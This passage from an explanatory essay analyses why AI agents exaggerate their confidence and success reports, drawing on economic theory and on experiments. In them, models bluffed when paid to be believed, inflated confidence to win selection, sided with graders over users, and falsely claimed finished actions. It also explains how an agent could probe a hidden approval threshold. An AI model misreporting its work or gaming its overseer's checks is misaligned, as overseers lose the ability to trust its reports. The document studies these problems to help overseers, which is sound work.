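The agent in the opening example, by contrast, wanted the highest estimate it could get on every task, as would an agent that earns a fee for each accepted job whatever the outcome. An agent that also loses something when accepted work fails has a smaller bias, and its reports can still be somewhat informative.

### When exaggeration has a cost

Lying may hurt the reporter, for example because an audit might expose it. Some readers may also believe whatever they are told, and misleading them too much can backfire. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, showed that under either condition reports can be inflated yet fully informative, provided the scale has no upper end.

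Suppose an agent reports how many hours of human work it saved, and wants its readers' average belief to be 2 hours above the truth. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, if a quarter of the readers are credulous, the agent adds 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 hours to every report. Readers who know about this exaggeration can apply a fixed correction, subtracting 8 hours to get the exact truth. Credulous readers overestimate by 8 hours, so the average belief is 2 hours too high. If only a tenth of readers were credulous, the agent would add 20 hours.

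Confidence is different because it can't exceed 100%. Kartik proved that with such a limit, some information is always lost if telling the truth carries the smallest penalty for each reporter, however large the penalty for lying. Every agent has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from agents with slightly lower chances, but near the top they run out of higher numbers, so the agents with the best chances all make the same report.

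His worked example adds a lying cost of k × (report − truth)² to the agent's loss in the cheap-talk game. Agents with lower chances then follow this rule, where t is the true chance and r is the report:

e^(−kr/b) = 1 − (k/b) × (r − t)

With b at 0.25, cheap talk would convey nothing. Setting k at 1 gives these reports:

| True chance | Report | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
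| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 65% | 89% | 65% |
| 66% to 100% | 100% | 83% |

Below 66%, the overseer can recover the exact truth, but not with a single discount factor, because the right factor rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Above 66%, reports bunch together, so she can't distinguish an agent that is barely good enough from one that is certain to succeed. Halving the penalty for lying lowers the point where bunching starts to 46%, and doubling it raises that point to 81%.

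Honest agents do badly under such a correction. If an agent with a 50% chance reported 50%, the overseer would take it for an exaggeration and estimate 28%. So each agent exaggerates partly because the overseer expects it to.

A penalty with no limit might prevent the bunching at 100%. Under the log loss, the penalty for failing after a report of 100% is infinite, so any agent with some chance of failing would report less than 100%. The quadratic cost in Kartik's example does not have this effect.

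### Why the overseer shouldn't keep refitting

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an AI agent that gains both from accurate reports, through a proper scoring rule, and from approval of its work. They find that the overseer can predict the agent's exaggeration and set a bar for approval that allows for it.

Suppose the overseer wants work with at least a 60% chance of being right, and the agent is scored with a Brier penalty. Reporting r when the true chance is p raises the agent's expected penalty by (r − p)². If approval is worth 0.09 in the same units, the agent will exaggerate by up to 30 points to get it, since 0.3² = 0.09. The overseer should therefore approve only reports of at least 90%. An agent with a 60% chance is just willing to report 90%. An agent with a 50% chance would add 0.16 to its expected penalty by doing so, which is more than approval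 is worth, so it reports 50%. The overseer accepts exactly the work she wants, although every agent with a chance between 60% and 90% reports 90%.

The overseer in the opening example used this bar, since a discount factor of 0.67 and a threshold of 60% also require a report of 90%. It failed there because false reports carried no penalty. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the bar doesn't depend on how common good and bad tasks are. The overseer can also replace the sharp cut-off with an approval rate that rises with the report, provided it rises steeply enough. If the rise is slightly too gentle, the loss is small, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

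But no bar works perfectly if approval is worth too much. An agent with a 60% chance loses only 0.16 by claiming 100%. If approval were worth 0.30, every agent with a chance above about 45% would claim 100%, and the overseer could not tell them apart.

The overseer also has to keep the bar at 90%. If the work's true chances of being right are spread evenly, work reported at 90% is right 75% of the time. That is well above the 60% she needs, so she will be tempted to accept lower reports too. If she lowers the bar until work reported exactly at the bar is right 60% of the time, the bar ends up at 75%, and agents with a true chance as low as 45% exaggerate by 30 points to reach it. Her correction then fits the data, but her decisions are worse because she accepts some work with less than a 60% chance of being right.

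Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, make a more general argument for committing to a rule in advance. In their model, a reported number depends on the true value and on the reporter's gaming ability, which is how strongly the reporter inflates the number when more depends on it. The reader estimates the true value by multiplying the report by a slope and adding a constant. If the right slope is 1 when nobody has a reason to game, a naive reader uses 1, and the reporters respond by inflating. If she keeps refitting the slope to new reports, she might settle at 0.7. But the best slope might be 0.6, even though refitting to the data gathered under that rule would give 0.75.

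If gaming ability is unrelated to the true value, their equations give the following average squared errors. The errors are scaled so that ignoring the reports gives an error of 1, and the reader has already subtracted the average inflation.

| Rule | Slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reports | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody games | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Refit until the rule stops changing | 0.7 | 0.30 |
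| Commit to a lower slope | 0.6 | 0.27 |

Committing to the lower slope helps because setting the slope slightly below the refitted value noticeably reduces gaming and hardly worsens the fit. In this example, though, most of the gain comes from accounting for gaming at all.

Commitment also works only for a reader whose rule affects how reporters behave. Frankel and Kartik point out that one bank among many gains nothing by underusing credit scores, because borrowers respond to the whole market. One customer of a widely used AI model is in much the same position, but the model's developer, or a large group of customers with a common rule, might have enough influence for commitment to work.

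### When the overseer doesn't know what the agent stands to gain

A bar of 90% is right only if approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. If approval is worth 0.16, an agent will exaggerate by up to 40 points, and work with a 50% chance is approved. If it is worth 0.04, an agent will exaggerate by only 20 points, and the overseer refuses work with a chance between 60% and 70%, which she should approve. If she has agents of both kinds and can't tell them apart, no single bar is right for both.

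Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) studied this problem with company managers who report earnings to investors. Nguyen (2015) sets out their model step by step in *Reporting Bias*. A manager can add a bias to the true earnings figure. She gains x for each unit the share price rises, and only she knows x. She loses c/2 times the square of the bias. Investors set the price at a constant plus β times the reported earnings, so she adds a bias of (β/c) × x.

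Investors can work out the average bias and subtract it. They can't subtract the part that varies with x, and it acts as noise in the report. The slope β that results is:

β = σv² ÷ (σv² + σn² + (β/c)² × σx²)

Here σv² is the variance of the company's true value, σn² is the variance of the error in the manager's own information, and σx² is the variance of her stake. Suppose σv² and c are both 1 and the manager knows the true value exactly. If investors know her stake, β is 1 and they can work out the true value exactly from the report. With a stake variance of 1, β falls to 0.68, and with a variance of 10 it falls to 0.39. The share of the original uncertainty that remains after the report is 1 − β, so it rises from 0 to 32% and then to 61%.

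The formula for β doesn't include the average stake. Investors can fully correct a large exaggeration if they can predict it, but they lose information when the exaggeration varies from manager to manager, even if it is smaller. The same holds for agents in a simple case. If an agent always adds 30 points, a report of 90% means 60%. If it adds 10 points half the time and 30 points the other half, a report of 90% could mean 80% or 60%, and an overseer who subtracts the average of 20 is wrong by 10 points every time.

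In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), stronger incentives make a report reveal more about the reporter's ability to game it and less about what the reader wanted to know. Showing the same report to additional readers can also make it less informative for the existing ones. An agent's completion message to a single user might therefore become less reliable if it also counted towards a public ranking.

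### Reputation

An agent that exaggerates may lose future work. Sobel (1985) and Benabou and Laroque (1992) studied advisers who meet the same client repeatedly, when the client doesn't know whether the adviser is honest. As Morris (1997) summarises their results, a dishonest adviser sometimes tells the truth to build up trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. Reputation therefore reduces lying but doesn't eliminate it, and a good record on small jobs is only weak evidence that an agent will be honest on a large one, where it would gain more by exploiting the client's trust.

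Those papers assumed that honest advisers always tell the truth. Morris dropped that assumption and found that concern for their reputation can make honest advisers lie too. Suppose an honest agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, and reports "high" or "low" accordingly. A dishonest agent with the same abilities always reports "high". The overseer initially thinks her agent is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

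| What the overseer sees | Probability that the agent is honest |
|---|---|
| Before any report | 50% |
| "High", then success | 43% |
| "High", then failure | 11% |
| "Low" | 100% |

The honest agent loses trust by truthfully reporting "high", even when it then succeeds, because dishonest agents say "high" more often. It can protect its reputation by saying "low" about work it expects to get right. In Morris's model, the honest adviser does this for the client's sake, so that the client will listen to later advice. The honest adviser tells the truth in at least one equilibrium if the present decision matters enough, but if that decision matters too little compared with the future, its advice conveys no information in any equilibrium.

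When the client fears a well-informed bad adviser who always leans one way, honest advisers have a reason to lean the other way. They gain by telling the truth if the bad adviser's preferences instead differ from the client's in no particular direction.

Another distortion arises when bad advisers are honest but incompetent. Such advisers are more often wrong in surprising ways, so to avoid being mistaken for one, a competent adviser may withhold a surprising finding until it has built a reputation by reporting safer findings. Arghal and colleagues cite Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) on the same motive, the wish to seem well informed. An agent with this motive would slant its reports towards what the overseer already expects and leave out the news she most needs.

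Reputation also can't sustain full honesty in the Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues' model for AI agents. If the user believed every agent was honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so a false report would not harm the agent's reputation.

### Which AI agents could offset a discount

These models all assume that the reporter benefits from a higher corrected report and understands how the reader will respond. An agent that is honestly mistaken about its abilities meets neither condition, so a discount gives it no reason to change its reports. An agent can offset a correction only if its reward depends on the corrected report and it has some way to learn the correction rule.

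An agent may learn the correction rule in context, from its instructions or from seeing which reports the overseer accepts. It will adjust its reports to the rule only if getting them accepted would serve a goal it has. Even then it may not adapt, since some models in Barkan's tests hardly changed their estimates after repeated failures in the same session. The agent has little to learn from if the overseer applies the correction in a separate program and the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones.

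Training can adapt a model's reports to the overseer's discounting rule even if the model never works out that rule. If a developer rewards the model whenever a report passes the overseer's threshold, training will favour the kinds of report that pass.

This can happen even when the developer tries to reward accuracy. Suppose the developer multiplies each report by 0.67 and then applies the Brier score to the result. For a task with a 60% chance, the best report is 90%, because that becomes 60% after correction. The model learns the exaggeration the correction was meant to remove. It also learns to report 100% for every chance above 67%, so those reports bunch together as in Kartik's example. The developer should score the report as the model stated it and apply any correction afterwards.

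A developer can offset customers' discounts without intending to, through its choice of which model version to release. If it compares candidates by how often customers accept their work, it may pick one that sounds more confident. Each customer may use a different correction, so this selection can respond only to what the corrections have in common. A discount used by a whole industry would therefore be easier to offset than one based on a single customer's private record.

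If the agent learns in context, the whole sequence in the opening example could happen in one session. If it adapts only through training or the choice of versions, each step has to wait for a new release, when the overseer should be relearning her correction anyway.

Most of the theory also assumes that the reporter knows the truth, and an agent can hide only what it knows. If the reviewing agents in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues had all reported 100%, an overseer would have lost little information, because their actual reports barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. She could lose more from inflated claims about finished work, such as having read every file, because the agent can usually tell from its context whether they are true.

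An overseer can watch her own records for signs of adaptation. In the model of Lovén and Tarkoma, reports pile up exactly at the bar, and few or none fall just below it. In the opening example, the discount factor keeps falling even though the audited success rate stays at 55%. An honestly mistaken agent would have no reason to produce either pattern, though a new version or a changed prompt could also shift its reports.

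### Keeping the correction secret

Keeping the size of the discount secret doesn't protect against exaggeration if exaggerating carries no penalty. An agent that doesn't know the bar is at 90% can't aim for 90%, but it can report 100%, which is at least as good for it as any other report under every rule that treats higher reports more favourably.

When exaggeration has a cost, keeping the bar secret discourages it but also keeps out good work. Suppose the agent for which approval is worth 0.09 knows only that the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 80% and 100%. If its work has a chance below about 69%, exaggerating isn't worthwhile, so it reports honestly and the overseer refuses the work. If the chance is just above 69%, the agent reports 91% and passes a little over half the time. With a known bar of 90%, all work with a chance of 60% or more would have passed.

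In other settings, hidden or random rules do better. Frankel and Kartik cite Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) on how randomised rewards can reduce gaming, and Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the cost of manipulation.

It is also hard to keep the bar secret. If the agent sees whether each report passed, it can locate a fixed bar between 50% and 100% to within a point in six tries by halving the range each time. If only some agents find the bar, their reports will rise while the others' stay the same. The overseer then doesn't know how much to subtract from any one report, which is the problem investors had with managers' unknown stakes.

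Keeping the discount factor secret is most useful when an agent's bias is still a habit and not yet a response to being discounted. Leaving the factor out of the agent's instructions has no downside and gives it no target within the session. But if the overseer's decisions feed into the reward, training can still adapt the agent's reports to the discount, even if nobody writes the rule down. Keeping those decisions out of the training data therefore matters more than hiding the number from the agent.

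## Experiments that give models a reason to misreport

In theory, a reporter exaggerates if it gains from being believed and loses little if caught. Two groups of researchers tested whether language models do the same by making a model's payoff depend on the confidence it stated.

### A fee for being believed

In the Confidence Game, devised by Arghal and colleagues, a user decides in each of two rounds whether to pay an agent to do a task or do it herself. A finished task is worth 1, her own effort costs 0.50 and the agent's fee is 0.10, so she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which, and it reports its chance of success as either "85%" or "15%". Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and the others find 20% easy. The user starts with some belief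 about whether her agent is able and whether it is honest, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium here, because a user who expected it would put every failure down to bad luck. Once she expects some bluffing, a failure can cost the agent her trust. Suppose one failure would lose it the second round's fee. A bluff on a hard task then earns the fee now, with an 85% chance of losing the next one. If the agent gives the first round a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ, it should bluff every time when:

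δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

This works out to a weight above 0.46. A more patient agent should bluff only some of the time, and an agent whose reputation would survive a failure should always bluff.

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. Over 4,000 trials with different beliefs and weights, it reported "85%" on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones.

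The model's bluffing rate was about the same at the three weights below 0.46 and 12 to 16 points higher at the one weight above it. But the rate rose at least as much where a failure could not have cost the agent anything, and where it should have bluffed every time to maximise its fee. The model's estimates help explain this. On average, it put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68% in cases where she was certain to accept. It therefore exaggerated less than a perfect fee-maximiser would have, and a model that understood its overseer better might exaggerate more.

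### Losses that no correction recovers

Over 100 tasks in a single round, bluffing by an able agent can reduce the user's gain from 20 to about 15. If the agent is honest, she delegates the 80 easy tasks and gains 0.25 on each compared with doing it herself, or 20 in total. If it bluffs on 56% of the 20 hard tasks, it marks about 11 of them "85%", the same as the easy ones. She loses 0.45 on each of those she delegates, or about 5 if she delegates them all.

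If she knows how often the agent bluffs, she can work out that a report of "85%" really means 76%. That is still above 60%, so she delegates the same tasks as before and loses the same 5. Her corrected number is right on average, but she still can't tell which 11 tasks are the hard ones.

With a less able agent, only 20 of the 100 tasks are easy, and honest reports would gain the user 5. If this agent bluffs as often, it marks about 45 hard tasks "85%", and a user who believes the reports ends up 15 worse off than if she had done everything herself. A user who allows for the bluffing works out that tasks marked "85%" have only a 37% chance of success, so she delegates nothing and ends at zero. She avoids 15 of the 20 she would have lost to the bluffing, but still misses the gain of 5 because she can no longer tell which tasks are easy.

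Arghal and colleagues did this calculation for both rounds and for all the initial beliefs they tested. Because of bluffing, a user who took reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Lost information, which no correction can recover, accounted for 71% of that loss, and she could have avoided the rest by discounting the reports. The lost-information share was 59% when one agent in ten was honest and 95% when nine in ten were, because a user who mostly trusts her agents keeps delegating even after allowing for the bluffing. These figures depend on the assumption, which the experiment did not test, that the agent bluffs on every hard task in the second round.

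### The same game with real questions

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered multiple-choice maths questions twice, once when asked plainly and once inside the game, and could state any confidence from 0 to 1. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
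| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Right answers among reports of 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from worse answers, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. Accuracy still dropped when they shortened the game prompt, removed the instruction to reason, or lifted the limit on output length. Perhaps the game distracted the model from the maths.

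The loss of discrimination is better evidence of misreporting. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%, much like the bunching at the top of the scale that Kartik's theory predicts. An overseer who had learned a discount factor of 0.88 from the plain answers would have corrected the average game report to 76%, which is about 9 points too high.

The experiment provides little evidence about what a model would do unprompted, because the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that it was a "strategic" agent, that such agents need not report the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. No other model was tested. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt's wording, with bluffing rates ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. Because the rates were high under all five, the direction of the result is fairly secure, at least for a model told to pursue a fee.

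### Competing for a place

Agents can also exaggerate to get selected over other agents. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents find web documents for each of 200 queries. The final answer could use material from only two of them. The agents ran on two small Qwen models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers held each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked it to state its confidence again under different payoffs.

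When the agents gained only by being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher than when they were neutrally asked to restate it. Of the agents that had started below the cut-off for selection, 95.8% raised their reports above it. Adding a Brier penalty reduced the difference to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off. This comparison isolates the incentive better than the Confidence Game does, because the models, the work and the evidence were the same in every condition.

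A short calculation explains why the penalty didn't stop the exaggeration. Suppose an agent believes its chance is q and needs to report q + d to be selected. Exaggerating by d raises its expected Brier penalty by d². If the penalty has weight η and selection is worth b, exaggerating pays when:

b > η × d²

In the example from Lovén and Tarkoma's model, b is 0.09 and the weight is 1, so the limit is 30 points. A weight of 9 reduces that to 10 points, and a weight of 100 to 3 points. No finite weight reduces it to zero, because selection brings the full benefit while the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is almost nothing. Their remedy is to raise the cut-off for selection, which is harder when agents compete for a fixed number of places, because the cut-off then depends on what the other agents report.

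### Making the truth pay

Zhou and colleagues propose a scheme that makes honest reporting the best choice even near the cut-off. In addition to the Brier penalty, it changes the agent's reward in three ways. First, the overseer takes back the benefit of being selected, so selection is worth nothing in itself. Second, the agent receives a credit if it is selected and its work succeeds. Third, the agent loses an amount equal to the value that the others lose because it took their place.

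Suppose agent A has a 60% chance of success on a task, and agent B has a 70% chance and reports 70%. Only one agent can be selected, and a success by that agent is worth 1.

| | A reports 60% | A reports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selected | B | A |
| Benefit of selection, after compensation | 0 | 0 |
| Expected credit for success | 0 | 0.60 |
| Charge for displacing the other agent | 0 | −0.70 |
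| Expected Brier penalty | −0.24 | −0.33 |
| Total | −0.24 | −0.43 |

A does better by telling the truth and letting B have the place. If A's real chance of success were 80%, it would win the place with a truthful report, for an expected credit of 0.80 and a charge of 0.70. So A gains from being selected only when its work is more likely to succeed than the work it displaces.

The overseer can audit a random share of the work instead of checking every outcome. If she divides the credit and the penalty by that share, the average incentive stays the same. An agent audited one time in ten, for example, faces credits and penalties ten times as large. But she has to choose what to audit without regard to the reports, and include work that she did not select. Otherwise, an agent could influence its chance of an audit through what it reports. Rare audits also make the agent's rewards more variable.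 At an audit rate of 10%, rewards varied 15 times as much as with full checking in the web task, and 30 times as much in a second task where agents diagnosed database faults.

The earlier work that Zhou and colleagues build on had shown that compensation and the Brier penalty are enough to make the truth the best report. The charge and the credit increase how much an agent loses by making a false report that changes the selection. In the example, exaggerating lowers A's payoff by 0.19 with them and by 0.09 without them. This matters for agents that calculate their payoffs only roughly. With noise in those calculations, 11.2% of agents made an error that changed the selection under the full scheme, compared with 18.6% under the simpler one.

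Zhou and colleagues then let the models choose their reports using a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. The table compares the Brier penalty alone with the two schemes.

| | Brier penalty alone | With compensation | Full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that crossed the cut-off | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
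| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

Both schemes restored nearly honest reports, and the simpler one kept the selection correct more often. The tool accounts for much of this result, though, because with it the models only had to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues do not report how the models behaved under either scheme without the tool. Under the Brier penalty alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cut-off with the tool and 51.6% without it, so models that could see their payoffs exploited the weakness more.

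The proof also assumes that agents do not collude, care only about their average payoff in the current round, and can't change their work in response to the scheme. The hardest condition to meet is that the overseer must know exactly how much the agent benefits from being selected. If A's real chance were 69% and it had a hidden benefit of 0.05 from being selected, reporting 71% would take the place from B for a penalty of just over 0.01. When the researchers' estimate of the benefit was off by 5%, the full scheme made the same selection as honest reports would have in only 46.5% of queries, and the simpler one did so in about 15%.

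Even complete success would only have given the overseer the agents' honest beliefs, which she would still have had to recalibrate because they were inaccurate. The agents' initial confidence had a Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time.

### When higher stakes change nothing

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and score 0 for declining to answer. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions. The models' stated confidence barely changed, and they kept answering nearly every question.

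A model with confidence c should answer only if c is larger than (1 − c) × λ, or in other words if:

c > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the model needs to be 91% confident to justify answering, and with a penalty of 100, it needs to be 99% confident. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, nine of the ten models had an average stated confidence below 91% under the high penalties, so they should have declined many questions. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

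These results don't contradict those of Arghal and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues, because the incentives are different. Here the model was penalized for wrong answers and gained nothing by stating higher or lower confidence. The size of the penalty doesn't affect its chance of being right, so an honest reporter's confidence should not change with the penalty. The model's mistake was in deciding to answer.

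The prompts also differed. In the penalty experiment, each model had to act as "a careful expert test-taker", while the Confidence Game prompt described a strategic agent and had the model work out its payoffs before reporting. The wording clearly affects how much a model exaggerates, but it can't explain the rise Zhou and colleagues measured between two payoffs.

Differences between the models are harder to rule out. The penalty experiment used ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none of them took part in the other two experiments. Giving those ten models a payoff that depends on the number they state could settle the question. For now, the incentive looks like the main reason the results differ, and the prompt probably affects the size of the response.

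An overseer who only tells an agent that mistakes are heavily penalized should therefore not expect more cautious reports or more refusals. She could apply the confidence threshold herself. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this, every model scored better on Humanity's Last Exam at the high penalties, but still below zero, the score for declining every question. The models were so overconfident that many wrong answers passed the threshold, so an overseer has to recalibrate a model's confidence before comparing it with a threshold.

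### Learning to please the grader

All these experiments stated the payoff in the prompt. A model can also acquire a motive in training, where it may learn to do whatever earns a high grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls such a model a reward-seeker, meaning that it optimises for what it believes its grader rewards.

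Reward-seeking is hard to tell apart from helpfulness. Suppose researchers teach a coding model that its grader prefers a certain style, and the model adopts it. It may have done so to get a good grade, or because it inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues separate these motives by further training the model on invented documents that describe the grader as preferring one thing and its users or developers as preferring another. The model then has to satisfy one preference or the other. Because it learned these preferences in training and not from the prompt, it has less reason to suspect a test.

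They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This evidence comes from one run of an older model and concerns preferences in general, not reports of confidence or progress. But it supports the suspicion that training can teach a model to look successful to whoever grades it. Researchers could use the same method to teach a model that its overseer discounts its reports, then measure whether the reports rise to compensate.

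### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also use training to make reports more accurate. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT had models state a confidence p with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

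reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model whose true chance of being right is q does best by stating q, which gives it an expected reward of q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model also gains by answering better.

The choice of penalty matters because the model controls its answer as well as its stated confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the log loss can reward deliberate failure, even though it is a proper scoring rule like the Brier penalty. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports that honestly, its average reward is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, its reward is 0. Deliberate failure gives the higher reward whenever the model's real chance of being right is below about 65%. With the Brier penalty it never does, provided the penalty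 isn't weighted too heavily. At twice the weight, a model with a 40% chance would average −0.08 from an honest attempt and would again do better by failing on purpose.

Damani and colleagues found that, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, their reward improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later reported more mixed results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths questions and eight sets of general ones.

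| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, maths | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.732 | 0.642 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| The same, after preparatory training | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

The Brier penalty more than halved the calibration error on maths. On general questions the error fell by a third, but at 0.312 it was still as large as agent A's. An overseer who uses such a model on unfamiliar work still needs to correct its reports herself. The penalty also improved AUROC.

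Some error remains partly because a model can learn only from the confidence levels it reports. Before training, fewer than 5% of Qwen3-8B's reports were below 50%, even though many of its answers were wrong. A model that rarely reports 30% has few chances to learn that 30% would have earned a better reward. After training, Qwen3-8B's reports still bunched at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

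The preparatory training in the last row of the table widens the range first. The researchers had the model answer each question 50 times, then gave every answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, which average 40% across all 50 answers. They trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each target before applying the Brier reward.

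*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use reinforcement learning. It reads the probability that the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 when stating its confidence, and trains the model to lower the average Brier penalty across those numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on questions like those in training, but only from 0.377 to 0.196 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The improvement was also smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE on questions like those in training fell from 0.631 to 0.421, which is still very high.

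### Confidence that another agent relies on

When agents pass work along a chain, training them to report their confidence can help the next agent decide whether to check the work. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents to do this. The first agent answers part of a question and gives a probability that its answer is right. The second learns to use that probability as it finishes the task.

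On questions that require several web searches, the pair answered 59.0% correctly, compared with 47.5% for a pair trained without a confidence signal. The second agent searched more when the first was unsure. When the researchers hid the probability from the trained second agent, accuracy dropped to 50.0%. When one agent reviewed another's maths solution, hiding the probability lowered accuracy only from 78.7% to 77.4%, but replacing it with a random number lowered accuracy to 73.1%. An agent that has learned to rely on another agent's confidence can therefore do worse with a misleading number than with none.

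How the agent expressed its confidence made a large difference. The main version computes confidence as a probability from the model's internal scores for two marker words, one for high confidence and one for low. When the first agent wrote its confidence as text instead, AUROC on logic questions fell from 0.750 to 0.501, no better than guessing. Customers who see only a model's text can't use the main version.

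The training avoids the conflict that Zhou and colleagues created. The first agent's reward depends on its own answer and calibration, and its training stops before the second agent begins to learn, so the first agent is never rewarded for being believed.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

An agent's confidence that its work will pass can be accurate even if it skipped half the files or rigged a test, so overseers need more than confidence scores. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second message after its main answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and saying whether it had followed them. A grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

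A model may rig a test without the grader of its main answer noticing. If the model lost its reward by admitting this, training would favour silence. When the confession is rewarded separately, the model keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to get a good confession score. If the confession grader is also easy to fool, the model may learn to write confessions that only sound frank.

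OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In 4.4% of cases on average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, 22% of the misbehaviour would have gone unreported. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model often confessed without it, which fits Greenblatt's observation that models that overstate their work typically admit it when asked directly.

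Confessions work less well when the model hasn't detected its mistake, for example because it has a fact wrong or misread an instruction. An overseer can therefore expect a confession to reveal unopened files more reliably than a bug the model didn't detect.

She also has to be careful how she uses the agent's admissions. If she rejects work whenever the agent confesses to a fault, and the developer uses her decisions to train later versions, confessing will reduce the agent's reward after all.

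## Asking for evidence and auditing a sample

An overseer who doesn't trust an agent's report can ask for something she can check. Agents can shape some kinds of evidence almost as easily as a report, so she has to consider how often she would see the same evidence if the work had failed:

odds of success after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence after a success ÷ chance of it after a failure)

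Agent A succeeds on 60% of its tasks, so the odds that it succeeded on a given task are 1.5 to 1. Suppose it says "done" after 99% of its successes and 95% of its failures. A "done" is then only 1.04 times as likely after a success as after a failure, so it raises the estimate from 60% to 61%. A test that passes 95% of correct work and 20% of faulty work gives much stronger evidence. Its ratio is 4.75, so a pass raises the estimate from 60% to 88%. But if A can edit the test until 90% of its faulty work passes, a pass raises the estimate only to 61%.

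### From the agent's word to an independent repetition

An agent can shape its own summary more easily than any other evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations across eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those failures (36%) the closing message announced a refund or other action that had not happened. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

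False claims made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the end state, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. Telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, so Advani treats the idea that a second observer reduces false claims as a hypothesis.

Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps in which agents record their own result as "success" or "fail". Excluding two agent designs that recorded a success every time they finished, agents recorded a success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result. The share was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. This can still be consistent with METR's finding that agents often mislead on hard work, because agents fail hard tasks more often. For example, if they failed 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, they would falsely claim success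 on about 9% of all easy tasks and 35% of all hard ones.

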